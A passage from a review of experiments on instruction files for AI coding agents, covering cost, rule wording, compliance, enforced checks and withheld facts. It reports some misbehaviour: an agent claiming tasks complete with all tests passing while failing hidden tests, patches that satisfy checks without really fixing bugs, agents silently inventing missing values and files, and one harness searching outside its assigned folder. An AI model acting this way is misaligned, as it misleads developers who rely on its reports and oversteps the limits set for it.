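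Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The model processes its context again at every step, so input makes up nearly all the tokens in a session. In the trial by Lulla and colleagues, the median total tokens rose by 1.3% with the file, even though output fell. The mean total fell by about 10% because a few very long runs became shorter. Their typical task therefore finished sooner without using fewer tokens overall. The studies still disagree, because the agents in the ETH Zurich trial also took more steps with a file, and the GPT models produced more reasoning tokens.

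Khatri suggests that the differences in cost come from the mechanics of adding text to the prompt. A longer prompt does mean more input, but that doesn't explain why Lulla and colleagues' agent wrote less output. Khatri's suggestion also fits the ETH Zurich results poorly, since Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and a task's cost.

Another proposed explanation is who wrote the file. Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, points out that Lulla and colleagues used files that developers had written and maintained, which contain knowledge the agent cannot easily discover. Shepard and Albrecht also argue that how people produce the guidance is decisive. However, the developers' files in the ETH Zurich trial raised costs almost as much as the generated ones, so authorship cannot be the whole explanation. Shepard and Albrecht add that neither study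 varied the number of steps an agent may take. Their own experiment suggests that guidance helps an agent make good use of extra steps, but this affects how many tasks it solves more than what each one costs.

Differences between models do not explain the conflicting results well either. In the ETH Zurich trial, the developers' files raised the cost of GPT-5.2 in Codex from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, a 42% increase and the largest for any agent. Lulla and colleagues found savings with a closely related model, also in Codex.

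The contents of the files offer a better explanation. Removing the testing section from generated files cut costs substantially in the ETH Zurich trial, so an instruction that adds work can make an agent more expensive. An instruction can also make an agent cheaper by preventing work. Khatri found an example in opshin, whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without guidance, 2.4 times with the full file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the text available as a wiki page. With either form of guidance, its average running time fell from about 45 minutes to 34.

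Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment and treats it as exploratory. It covers at most five tasks, the differences were not statistically significant, and Codex's running time did not change. But the number of test runs fell along with the running time, which is a plausible mechanism for the result. Griffiths saw something similar on the harder task. The agent wasted time reorienting itself or running an unrequested production build in two of her five runs without a file, but in none of the runs with one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the general point that one concise command can lower the total cost by preventing failed exploration, even though it takes up space in every session.

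Lulla and colleagues selected files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They neither required nor excluded testing instructions, so it is uncertain how much the files' contents account for the savings they found. To settle this, researchers would need to vary the contents on the same tasks and measure both cost and correctness.

### A comparison on late-2026 models

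Newer models have since replaced the ones in these trials, and nobody appears to have repeated the ETH Zurich experiment on them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) is the closest substitute, though it is smaller. Dhuri tested Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. He built 20 small web applications, each with a three-step task, and wrote a 278-word instructions file. Claude Code worked through all 20 projects and the other agents through 12.

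The agents passed an average of 98.2% of the hidden tests at the final step without the file and 90.9% with it. Partly correct work counts toward these figures, so they are not comparable with success rates. Nearly all the decline came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Each of the other agents changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Codex CLI failed because it applied one rule more strictly than Dhuri had intended. The rule was about idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect, so a customer who presses "pay" twice is charged once. Under the rule, any handler that can be retried must require the caller to send an identifying key, with webhooks and payment calls given as examples. Codex CLI added this requirement to parts of the applications where it was not part of the task. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the new code rejected their requests.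 In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, the agent reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. It was referring to its own tests, which did pass, but its code had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

Dhuri acknowledges that this interpretation of the file was defensible. Another line told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of an ambiguous requirement, and a third told them to implement exactly what the task asked. He had not planned the conflict, and his hidden tests followed his own interpretation. Codex CLI passed every test when he gave it a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules, so the rules caused the failures, not the presence of a file. The same misreading occurred in six of the 12 projects, as expected for a badly worded line under the repetition reading. But three other agents given the same line did not make the mistake, so the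 effect of the wording depended heavily on the agent.

The study provides much less evidence about whether good guidance helps, because agents that already pass 98.2% of the tests have almost no room to improve. The applications were also tiny, with 65 to 124 lines of code in their main files, so an agent could quickly read that code and had little need for a guide to it. Dhuri ran each combination only once, so he cannot estimate how often Codex CLI would interpret the rule this way again.

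### What a success rate leaves out

Hidden tests miss much of what teams write instructions files for, such as the web shop's rule against editing files in `migrations/` by hand. Those files record changes to the structure of the database. An agent that edits an old one might pass every hidden test for its task, but a colleague's database would later no longer match the one customers use. Duplicated code and confusing names also make future work harder, and tests run once, just after the change, don't measure that.

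Ordinary tests also reveal little about security. A test of a login page usually checks that the right password works and a wrong one fails, but not whether an attacker could get in another way. Gloaguen and colleagues list security among the qualities they did not measure, and they cite earlier work in which instructions to write secure code made a significant difference. An instructions file could therefore improve a project's security without changing the success rate.

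The choice of projects limits the results further. Both CTXbench and Khatri's tasks use Python, a language that models know well from training. A developer quoted by InfoQ argues that instructions files are most valuable for knowledge that a model lacks and cannot quickly infer. He thinks such knowledge is common in private code and rare in public projects. This is plausible, and none of these trials used a company's private code. He also dismisses most public projects with an AGENTS.md as small, recent and largely AI-written, but that description does not fit CTXbench, whose projects each had at least 400 pull requests and whose tasks involved codebases averaging more than 3,000 files.

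*AI Agent Evaluations*, from the developers of the web framework Next.js, provides some evidence on unfamiliar tools. It tests 12 models on 21 tasks in the framework, with and without an AGENTS.md file that gives agents access to the framework's current documentation. In the March 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71% of the tasks without the file and 100% with it. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 86% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, rose from 19% to 52%. These gains are far larger than any in the ETH Zurich trial, as one would expect if a file helps most when it supplies facts that the model did not learn in training.

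However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The figures with the file include every task the agent had already solved without it, plus any newly solved ones, so they cannot fall. Some of the failed tasks might have passed on a second attempt without any documentation, and the method ignores any tasks on which the file made the agent do worse. Chance successes could easily explain one or two extra tasks out of 21, but Opus 4.6 solved six more, and nine of the 12 models improved by at least four.

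## Experiments that change what the instructions say or how they are enforced

Comparing agents with and without an instructions file shows what existing files do, but not whether a better file would do more. If agents are sensitive to what the instructions say, changing the text should change the code. In experiments, swapping general rules and rearranging the file had little measurable effect. Refining the text for a particular model and replacing advice with automatic checks had much clearer effects.

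### Random rules against expert rules

For *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 679 instructions files from public sources on GitHub and extracted 25,532 rules. About 65% of the rules were specific to one project, such as where to find an API key. The rest gave general advice on matters such as code style, testing and scope. The experiments test this general advice rather than the project-specific rules because it could apply to any project.

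They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing only the contents of CLAUDE.md. In the main comparison, the agent attempted 58 tasks once under each of eight conditions:

| Contents of CLAUDE.md | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Best-practice rules chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three community files drawn at random | 63.8% |
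| Popular community rules | 60.3% |
| The popular rules with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Rules from the same programming domain as the task | 56.9% |
| Rules from the wrong domain, such as web interface rules for Python tasks | 58.6% |
| Community CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% |

The random files and the expert rules both raised the success rate by 13.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any structured, roughly relevant text makes the model work more carefully, an effect they call context priming. If they are right, the presence of a file matters more than its quality, and good guidance would help little more than mediocre guidance, contrary to what the sensitivity reading predicts.

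However, developers had written the random files for real projects, so the files probably contained plenty of sensible advice. Shuffling was also a mild change, since a list of separate rules means much the same in any order. With 58 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it could have missed a ten-point advantage for the expert rules over the random ones. The researchers propose testing priming more directly by comparing full files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices", but they have not done this.

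### How the choice of tasks affects the gain

To choose the 58 tasks, the researchers ran the agent without rules three times on each of the benchmark's 500 tasks and kept tasks that it solved once or twice. Rules cannot improve results on a task that the agent always solves, and they are unlikely to help on one that it never solves. In pilot runs, the agent always solved 47% of tasks and never solved 27%, whatever the rules.

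This selection makes the gain look larger than it would be on the whole benchmark. A gain of 13.8 points on 58 tasks means the agent solved eight more tasks. If the rules made no difference to the other 442, as the researchers report, those eight would raise the success rate on the full benchmark by only 1.6 points, less than the average gain of 2.4 points from developers' files in the ETH Zurich trial.

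The selection enlarged the apparent effect but should not have favoured the rules. Reusing the screening runs as the no-rule results could have created a gain where none existed, because an agent that solved a task in one screening run out of three may have been unlucky and would do better in fresh runs whatever the file contained. But the paper reports 464 runs for this experiment, enough for a fresh run of all 58 tasks in all eight conditions.

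The comparison with no rules has a bigger problem. None of the seven sets of rules, taken individually, did significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on the fact that all seven did better. That would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but all seven use the same 58 runs without rules. If the agent did badly in those runs by chance, every set of rules would look helpful.

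The first experiment's no-rules result may well have been low by chance. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules. The seven sets of rules in the first experiment averaged 59.6%, which is no gain over this second result. On a smaller set of 35 tasks, the agent solved between 68.6% and 74.3% without rules, and 65.7% with a full set of 18 expert rules. The researchers acknowledge that the no-rules results differ and attribute part of the difference to variation between runs.

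The paper is therefore weak evidence that any set of rules helps, but better evidence that general advice neither helps nor hurts a strong model much on this kind of task. In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the number of rules from zero to 50, and the average success rate stayed between 59% and 67%.

Content can still matter. Dhuri found that a strictly worded rule hurt Codex CLI while a neutral file of the same length did not, which priming cannot explain. Much of the general advice in Zhang and colleagues' experiments described things a capable agent would do anyway, whereas Dhuri's rule called for extra work.

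### Prohibitions and directives

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* takes its title from a separate result about individual rules. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a file of 18 expert rules, then removed one rule at a time and reran the 35 tasks. The success rate fell by 20 points without the rule against refactoring unrelated code or adding unnecessary features, by 8.6 points without the rule against installing new dependencies (outside packages that the code relies on), and by 5.7 points without the rule against modifying unrelated files.

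Removing any of four other rules raised the success rate by more than five points. These rules told the agent to read existing tests, follow the project's code style, preserve backward compatibility and handle relevant edge cases. Removing any of the remaining 11 rules changed the rate by five points or less. Since all three helpful rules were prohibitions and all four harmful ones told the agent to do something, the researchers advise engineers to write down what an agent must not do rather than what it should do.

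The evidence for this advice is thin. With 35 tasks, five percentage points is less than two tasks, so whether a rule counts as helpful or harmful depends on very small differences. The pattern is statistically significant with a threshold of five points (p = 0.029) but not with one of ten (p = 0.25), and a test without a threshold gives p ≈ 0.13. Only the refactoring rule's result was significant by itself, and the researchers note that it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

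In another of their experiments, a prohibition tied for the worst result of any rule. They gave the agent each rule alone on 17 tasks that it normally solved, and it failed four of them when the only rule was the prohibition on new dependencies. It failed about two when they reran the tasks without rules, so the difference may be noise. But the same noise affects the results that favour prohibitions.

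The rules differ in content as well as grammar. The three helpful prohibitions all limit how much the agent changes, while the directives on edge cases and compatibility encourage more changes. The directive "Make minimal, targeted changes" also limits the work, and removing it reduced the number of successful tasks by only one. However, the rule against unnecessary refactoring, which has nearly the same meaning, stayed in the file, so this result doesn't show what either rule would do without the other. A better test would state the same requirement as a prohibition and as a directive. For the web shop, one file could forbid editing `migrations/` by hand, and another could tell the agent to generate those files with the proper tool.

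The benchmark probably favours agents that do only what a fix requires. Its tests come from small bug fixes, so an agent gets no credit for matching the project's style or handling a case that the original developers ignored, though a team might want both.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance instead of success and found little difference between the two kinds of rule. The study gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models broke 23.8% of the rules that demanded an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of those that forbade something or set a maximum. A language model made most of the judgements about whether a rule was broken, and a different model agreed with it only 62% of the time, so the three-point gap may mean nothing.

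Whether a rule opposed the model's habits mattered more. The researchers identified those habits by running the tasks without the rules and recording what the models did. For rules without such a record, they relied on their own judgement. All 12 models complied less often with rules that opposed their usual behaviour than with rules overall, by an average of 5.8 points. The gap was 13.1 points among verdicts that came from automatic checks alone.

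A high compliance rate can therefore exaggerate a file's influence. If an agent adds type annotations to every function without being asked, it will comply perfectly with the web shop's line on annotations, and deleting the line will change nothing. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' general rules can be good advice and still have no effect because the model already follows them.

### Refining a file with practice tasks

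Shepard and Albrecht tested whether trial and error could improve an instructions file written for a particular project. They began with a generated file for each of 12 Python projects. Each file combined a summary of the project's structure, which a parser extracted from the code, with general advice such as running the smallest relevant test first.

They then refined each file over three to five rounds, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that would later work as the coding agent. In each round, the model went through four steps:

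1. It invented ten bug-fixing tasks for the project.
2. It wrote a fix for each task, using the current version of the file.
3. It judged each fix and proposed changes to the file where the fix fell short.
4. It combined the proposals, and a script applied at most five of them.

The model had no tools during this process and could not run code. The researchers limited the finished file to 3,000 characters and did not use benchmark tasks in the refinement.

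The agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times in each condition. In all four trials, it solved the most tasks with the refined file and the fewest without guidance. Refinement accounts for 4.7 points of the total gain of 7.5, so refining the file helped more than adding an unrefined one. These figures cover every task, including 342 that the agent seldom or never solved under any condition, so they aren't inflated by selecting borderline tasks.

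The refined files were 63% longer on average than the generated ones, so the researchers cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of content. They also produced only one refined file per project, so the four trials measure how much the agent's results vary with the same file, but not how much the files would vary if the refinement were repeated.

It is also unclear which of the 104 lines that refinement added were helpful. Of these, 47% described a way of working, such as reproducing an error before fixing it, 30% described the project's structure, and 23% set standards for the output, such as showing real test results. Shepard and Albrecht think guidance mainly helps the agent find the right file. As evidence, they note that the refined files helped least on projects with predictable layouts, such as the web framework Django. But they have not tested a version without the structural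 lines.

Some of those lines look wrong. The refined file for Django refers to tests in `django/core/tests/` and `django/db/backends/sqlite3/tests/`, but Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level folder. A model that cannot open files could easily invent such paths. The agent still solved more Django tasks with this file (35.3%) than with the generated one (31.2%), so a file can help overall despite containing errors.

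The benefit also depended on how many steps the agent could take. With a limit of 25 steps, neither file helped. With 50, the agent solved 23.4% of the tasks with the refined file and 29.8% with the generated one, probably because the refined file prescribed a longer procedure and the agent ran out of steps before finishing it. The refined file did better only once the limit reached 100 steps, and its advantage grew at 200. The researchers tested each of the lower limits only once, so those results are less certain.

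The same text had very different effects on another model. Shepard and Albrecht repeated the experiment with Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which is about the same size as the Qwen model, running each condition once:

| Guidance | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 28.4% |
| Generated file | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| File refined by the same model | 33.0% | 27.0% |
| File refined by the other model | Not tested | 13.2% |

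The Qwen model's refined files cut Nemotron's success rate by more than half. Nemotron often wrote long descriptions of what it would do instead of running commands, and in many tasks it never produced a usable patch. When it finished a patch in the normal way, the patch was correct about as often as before.

This is strong evidence for the sensitivity reading, at least for small models with little room in their context. But it also means that a file's quality depends on which agent reads it. Engineers cannot judge a file without knowing the agent, yet AGENTS.md exists so that many different agents can read the same file. The varied responses to Dhuri's rule suggest that quality depends on the agent for much stronger models too.

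Several differences could explain why Shepard and Albrecht's results contrast with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested a far more capable model, gave it advice not tailored to the projects, and had too few runs to detect a gain of five points. Shepard and Albrecht had 2,000 results in each condition. Nobody has yet run their refinement procedure with a leading model and a full-sized context.

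### File length, position and contradictions

Engineers also get advice on how to arrange an instructions file, such as keeping it short and putting important rules first or last. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this kind of advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, which produced 16,050 functions. The experiment used a factorial design, varying several features and comparing results across their combinations.

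His measure was a marker comment. The instructions file required every new or modified function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. This is a useful test because a script can detect the comment reliably, every function gives one result, and the instruction is too simple to misunderstand. Agents also didn't add the comment by chance, since none of the 1,669 functions they wrote without an instructions file contained it.

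McMillan varied four features of the files, mostly with Sonnet 4.6 on a TypeScript web project:

| Feature | Versions tested | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

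None of these features had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did the combinations he tested. For length and contradiction, he also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The results were about 10 times more probable if length had no effect than if it had one, and the ratio for contradiction was about 19. For position and the number of files, an effect larger than about six points is unlikely, but a smaller one could exist.

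The result on contradictions is surprising, but the contradiction tested was mild. The second file said not to put non-documentation comments inside functions, and an agent could reasonably treat the marker as a specific exception to that general rule. A direct contradiction, such as one file requiring the marker and another forbidding it by name, might have more effect. Huang and colleagues tested direct conflicts between sources of instructions in a small experiment with nine older models. Rules in project files carried about as much weight as those in the system prompt or the user's message, and more than those in tool descriptions.

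The task affected compliance far more than the layout did. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Only one task modified existing code, so McMillan doesn't conclude that such work is harder in general. With the same file, Opus 4.6 complied 12.8 percentage points less often than Sonnet 4.6.

These findings apply to files of up to 500 lines and to one very simple rule, adding a marker comment, which requires no judgement and does not affect whether the code works. The study therefore does not show whether a longer file makes an agent worse at following a complicated rule. It does suggest that engineers have little to gain from moving lines around in a file of ordinary size.

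### How compliance changes during a session

The largest effect McMillan found was that of the order in which the agent wrote its functions. With each further function in a session, the odds that the agent added the marker fell by about 5.6% on average (an odds ratio of 0.944). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a compliance rate of two thirds means odds of 2 to 1. From that starting point, the rate would fall to about 65% after one more function and about 53% after ten.

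Compliance fell sharply over the first few functions and then levelled off or partly recovered, so describing the decline as steady is a simplification. In sessions where the agent left out the marker at least once, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, after which the agent still added the marker 55% of the time. The trend also differed between tasks. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function when the agent built the analytics page and by 4.5% when it reorganised the sidebar, but showed no overall trend when it added a login system.

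McMillan calls the finding exploratory because he had not planned to study it and tested the pattern on the same results in which he noticed it. The decline is much too consistent across more than 11,000 functions to be easily explained by chance, and it went in the same direction on a second project and with Opus 4.6. The main worry is that agents choose the order in which they write code, so functions that come late in a session may differ from earlier ones in ways that affect compliance.

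He found some signs of this. The partial recovery late in sessions came mostly from an increase in page and layout files, where compliance stayed high throughout. But among component files alone, compliance on the analytics page fell from 98% at the start of a session to 14% near the end. To learn whether session length causes the decline, researchers would have to control the order of the work or remind the agent of the rule partway through.

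Dhuri tested whether agents follow the rules less closely as a three-step task goes on, but the result was inconclusive. His automatic checks flagged slightly more suspected bugs in the third step than in the first, but the difference could be due to chance. All 31 bugs that the checks flagged in the study were false alarms. He also planned a condition that repeated the rules at every step, but did not run it.

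If compliance does decline as the work goes on, amplification would be weaker in both directions, because a false line would spread fewer errors and a true line would do less good. The earlier formula for uncaught errors leaves this out, since it uses a fixed number for the share of sessions in which an agent follows a false line. Declining compliance could also make the project inconsistent if an agent follows a convention in some functions and ignores it in others.

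### Checks that advise and checks that block

An instruction in a file works only if the model takes it into account at the right moment. An automatic check is a program that runs outside the model and gives the same result however long the session has lasted, and it can point to the exact line that broke the rule. Its effect depends on whether it only reports the problem or stops the agent from continuing until the problem is fixed.

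*EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between reporting and blocking. The system repairs bugs in stages, with a check between stages. It uses the error output from a failing test to pick three suspicious pieces of code, and the agent must work on those. It then checks that the agent's patch applies and compiles. Next, it runs tests that reproduce the bug, and only a patch that passes them goes on to the project's full test suite. If patches keep failing, the system sends the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere.

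For comparison, the researchers built an advisory version that ran the same checks and showed the agent the same results, but always let it go on to the next stage. They ran both versions on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No checks | 68.3% |
| Checks that only advise | 72.7% |
| Checks that block progress | 81.0% |

Showing the agent the results of the checks raised the success rate by 4.4 points, and making the checks binding raised it by another 8.3 (95% range 5.7 to 11.1). Enforcement also cut the average cost of a task from $0.034 to $0.01. The researchers don't break this saving down, but an agent that cannot proceed with a broken patch is less likely to waste work on it.

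This is the clearest comparison of advice and enforcement, because the agent had the same information in both versions. But the advice was a fresh report on the agent's own patch, which should be harder to overlook than a line in an instructions file that the harness loaded at the start of the session. The gap between a written rule and a blocking check may therefore be even larger than the gap here.

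The checks were also closely related to the final grade. A patch that doesn't compile or fails to fix the reproduced bug will almost certainly fail the hidden tests too, so blocking it can only help. Enforcing a naming convention would not have the same effect on success. An agent that must pass a check may also find a way to pass it without doing what the check is for. When the researchers inspected 100 successful patches from four benchmarks, they found 12 that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug.

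### Turning written rules into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to convert the rules in an AGENTS.md instructions file into small programs that enforce them. If the file forbids the command `npm run compile`, for example, the tool intercepts the command and shows the agent the rule it was about to break. Other checks look for forbidden patterns in the code or forbidden dependencies between modules.

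Sharma generated instruction files for the 12 projects in SWE-bench Lite from their existing documentation and settings, then ran GPT-5.2 on all 300 tasks. With the file alone, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. Adding automatic checks raised that share to 88.3% and the success rate from 53.0% to 57.3% (p = 0.031 for the success rate).

The compliance figures overstate the tool's benefit, because its own checks determined what counted as a violation and the agent saw their results while it worked. The smaller gain in success is more convincing, because the hidden tests were independent of the tool. Extra rounds of feedback, which the agent with the file alone did not get, were not enough to produce this gain. The feedback also had to be specific and reliable. In a third condition, another language model reviewed the patches against the file and gave feedback for up to five rounds,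 and the agent solved only 52.3% of the tasks.

Many rules are hard to convert into automatic checks. A script can easily detect a change to the web shop's `migrations/` folder, but not whether a function has a clear name. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that writes programs to check simple rules directly and uses a language model to judge rules that need interpretation. If the system cannot build a reliable check for a clear rule, it leaves the rule as written advice, and it ignores ambiguous rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of real instructions files, produced accepted measurement scripts for 62.9% of 6,552 instructions, even though it had already selected only explicit instructions with observable results.

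Enforcement also makes a false rule harder to ignore. Suppose the web shop had turned its written instruction to store prices in cents into a blocking check, then later moved to `Decimal`. An agent that noticed the change in the code could ignore the written instruction, but the check would reject its correct work every time. In terms of the formula, the agent would follow the false assumption in nearly every relevant session.

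However, a check can reveal that a rule is out of date. If the shop's developers ran the check on the whole project after the move, it would fail on every module that used `Decimal`, whereas the sentence in AGENTS.md would not reveal the problem. Sharma argues that each blocked action forces developers to decide whether the agent or the rule is wrong. Doing this well would take some patience, because the checks can also be wrong. Sharma ran the generated checks on the existing code of the 12 projects and found 5,435 possible violations. Human reviewers examined a sample of 384 and found that about one in six was a false alarm.

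## Experiments that withhold facts from the agent

Changing general advice in an instructions file had little measurable effect on a strong model. Researchers have also tested agents' sensitivity to context by withholding a fact that the work depends on, and they found much larger effects than in the trials of instructions files. They also found that many agents guess the missing fact without saying so.

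### Coherence debt

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, treat every edit as depending on a set of facts, such as the name of a function, the value of a setting or a rule that a test checks. The agent can get each fact from its context or from what the model memorised in training. Coherence debt is the number of needed facts that neither source supplies:

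**D(e) = |C \ (R ∪ K)|**

C is the set of facts that the edit e needs, R is the set of facts in the context when the agent writes the edit, and K is the set of facts that the model has memorised. The expression |C \ (R ∪ K)| is the number of facts the edit needs that are neither in the context nor memorised.

Suppose the web shop has moved to `Decimal` and a developer asks an agent to add gift cards. A correct edit needs five facts:

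- The checkout page will call a function named `redeem_card` (in the request).
- The shop stores prices as `Decimal` values (in a file the agent has opened).
- The shop records payments in a table named `ledger` (in another file the agent has opened).
- Python's `Decimal` type rounds numbers in a particular way (memorised).
- Gift cards expire after three years (known only to the shop's owner).

Three of the five facts are in the context and the model has memorised a fourth, so the debt is 5 − 4 = 1. A line in AGENTS.md stating the expiry period would reduce it to zero. A line explaining how `Decimal` rounds would leave it at 1, because the model already knows that.

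The definition counts each fact as either available or missing, so it does not cover false statements in the context. The researchers tested those separately, using written standards that contradicted the code. The definition is also hard to apply to ordinary work, because two correct solutions to the same task may need different facts. The researchers therefore built tasks for which they knew the needed facts in advance.

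### Invented and renamed libraries

One experiment used four invented programming interfaces (the names and rules through which other code uses a library), each with an old and a new version. The task was to update three files to the new version, and a script checked 12 requirements.

In the closed-book condition, the models received a description of the task but no files or tools. None of the 154 trials, which covered seven families of models, met even one requirement. The researchers then put the list of changes and the old files in the prompt. With these facts, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine requirements, and 213 met all 12.

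The contrast is extreme but unsurprising, because a model cannot guess newly invented names. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the contrast as a calibration for their other tests. A more informative variation used a fifth invented interface, which resembled a common pattern in the programming languages Rust and Elm. Five model families typically met three of its 12 requirements without seeing any files. A model can therefore fill some gaps by analogy if a project follows familiar conventions.

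To measure how much memory contributed, the researchers had models update two applications to a newer version of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, and graded the results with 79 tests. In 32 of 36 closed-book trials, the models passed the same 53 tests. The researchers then renamed the library and its parts (`BaseModel` became `RexBase`, for example) without changing how they worked. After the renaming, models from all seven families passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials. Those 24 tests covered ordinary application code, while the tests the models failed depended on the renamed parts.

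Models from different companies failed in the same places, so switching agents or asking a second agent to review the first one's work may not reveal a missing fact. Models' memory of a library's original names can also cause errors. When the researchers renamed only some of Pydantic's parts, models often went back to the old names or mixed old and new names in one file. They used the new name consistently for 30% of the renamed parts when there were five, and for only 18% when there were ten or more.

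### Missing facts and distant facts

The researchers also generated projects made of eight independent groups of three files. The code in each group depended on a secret number stored in one place, and four tests checked each group. They removed the number from some groups and left the rest alone:

| Secret numbers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed, out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

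Each missing fact caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. The agents did not recover any of the missing numbers, but their work on the other groups did not suffer. Failures rose in proportion to the number of missing facts partly because the experiment used groups that had nothing in common. In a real project, a fact such as how the shop stores prices may affect dozens of files, so leaving it out would do far more damage.

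More capable models and more computation did not help. With half the numbers missing, four Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's model in Codex CLI all completed between 50% and 53% of the work. When all the facts were available, one of these agents processed 12.5 times as much text as another to reach the same perfect score. These results limit the objection that agents will correct poor context themselves as they improve, because even a more thorough search of a project cannot find a number that nobody wrote down.

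The position of a fact in the context made no measurable difference. The researchers stated the needed value in the prompt, then inserted up to 128,000 characters of irrelevant text between it and the instruction that used it. Claude Sonnet solved all 24 tasks at every distance and none when the value was missing. Two other models, working without tools, did equally well at distances of up to 200,000 characters. The test could have missed small effects because every run with the value succeeded. But one model solved only 8% to 19% of the tasks in a harder version, and its results did not decline with distance either. Similarly, McMillan found that the position of a rule in an instructions file had no detectable effect.

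Mohammadi and colleagues did not see the decline in compliance that McMillan found as a session went on. They stated 16 rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent followed every rule to the end without rereading them, and the longest sessions reached about 140,000 tokens. McMillan's agents wrote many functions within one large task, whereas these agents received a new, small task each time, which may have helped. The rules also stayed in the context throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when a harness summarises a long session and drops a fact.

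### Guessing and reporting a gap

What an agent does about a missing fact matters more for the amplification claim than how many tests it fails. To study this, the researchers deleted all eight files that held the secret numbers, so no agent could complete the task correctly. They then recorded whether the agent reported that it was blocked, created a missing file itself, or simply carried on:

| Harness | Model | Reported being blocked | Carried on | Created a missing file |
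|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus | 8 of 8 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Fable | 6 of 8 runs | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet | 2 of 8 runs | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Haiku | 1 of 8 runs | 4 | 3 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 0 of 8 runs | 8 | 0 |
| opencode | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 runs | 6 | 0 |

Agents that carried on typically put placeholders or made-up values in the code. In one run, an agent created all eight missing files, invented their contents and continued with the task.

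The lost interception reading therefore fits some agents much better than others. When Opus reports a missing value, the developer learns that the team has never written it down, but when GPT-5 guesses, the reviewer gets plausible code with no sign of which parts are guesses. Two teams with the same gap in their documentation could see very different numbers of uncaught errors, depending on which agent they use.

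Each agent ran only six to eight times, so only the large differences are reliable. Haiku's rate was similar in a separate set of 96 runs, where it reported being blocked 13.5% of the time. The two agents that never reported the gap also used different harnesses from the Claude models, so the model may not be the only cause. The figure for opencode is the least certain, because the researchers excluded that harness from a related experiment after it searched outside its assigned folder.

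The gap was also unusually easy to notice because the agent needed files that did not exist. Agents probably report a gap less often when it is an unwritten rule, such as the expiry period for gift cards, because no file is missing.

Agents can also keep working when a fault in their environment blocks them. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for asking a human and instructions on when to use it. This cut the share of blocked runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

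### Vague task descriptions

Context is probably missing most often from the request itself. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer described the problem and added little else. Only 7% of the task descriptions in two versions of SWE-bench were that sparse. The comparison leaves out any detail developers may have supplied later in the session.

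The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and gave them to seven models, which could not ask questions. The success rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. Rewriting tasks in a casual style without removing information had no significant effect, so the style of the requests did not cause the drop.

To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time and tested four of the models. For bug fixes, leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the success rate by 8.0 points. Leaving out the steps for reproducing the bug, details of the environment and other extras lowered it by a total of only 1.8 points, which was not significant. An agent can often reproduce a bug by running the code, but it can't find out that way what the user wants the code to do. For feature requests, leaving out the reason for the feature lowered the success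 rate by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was significant for only one model.

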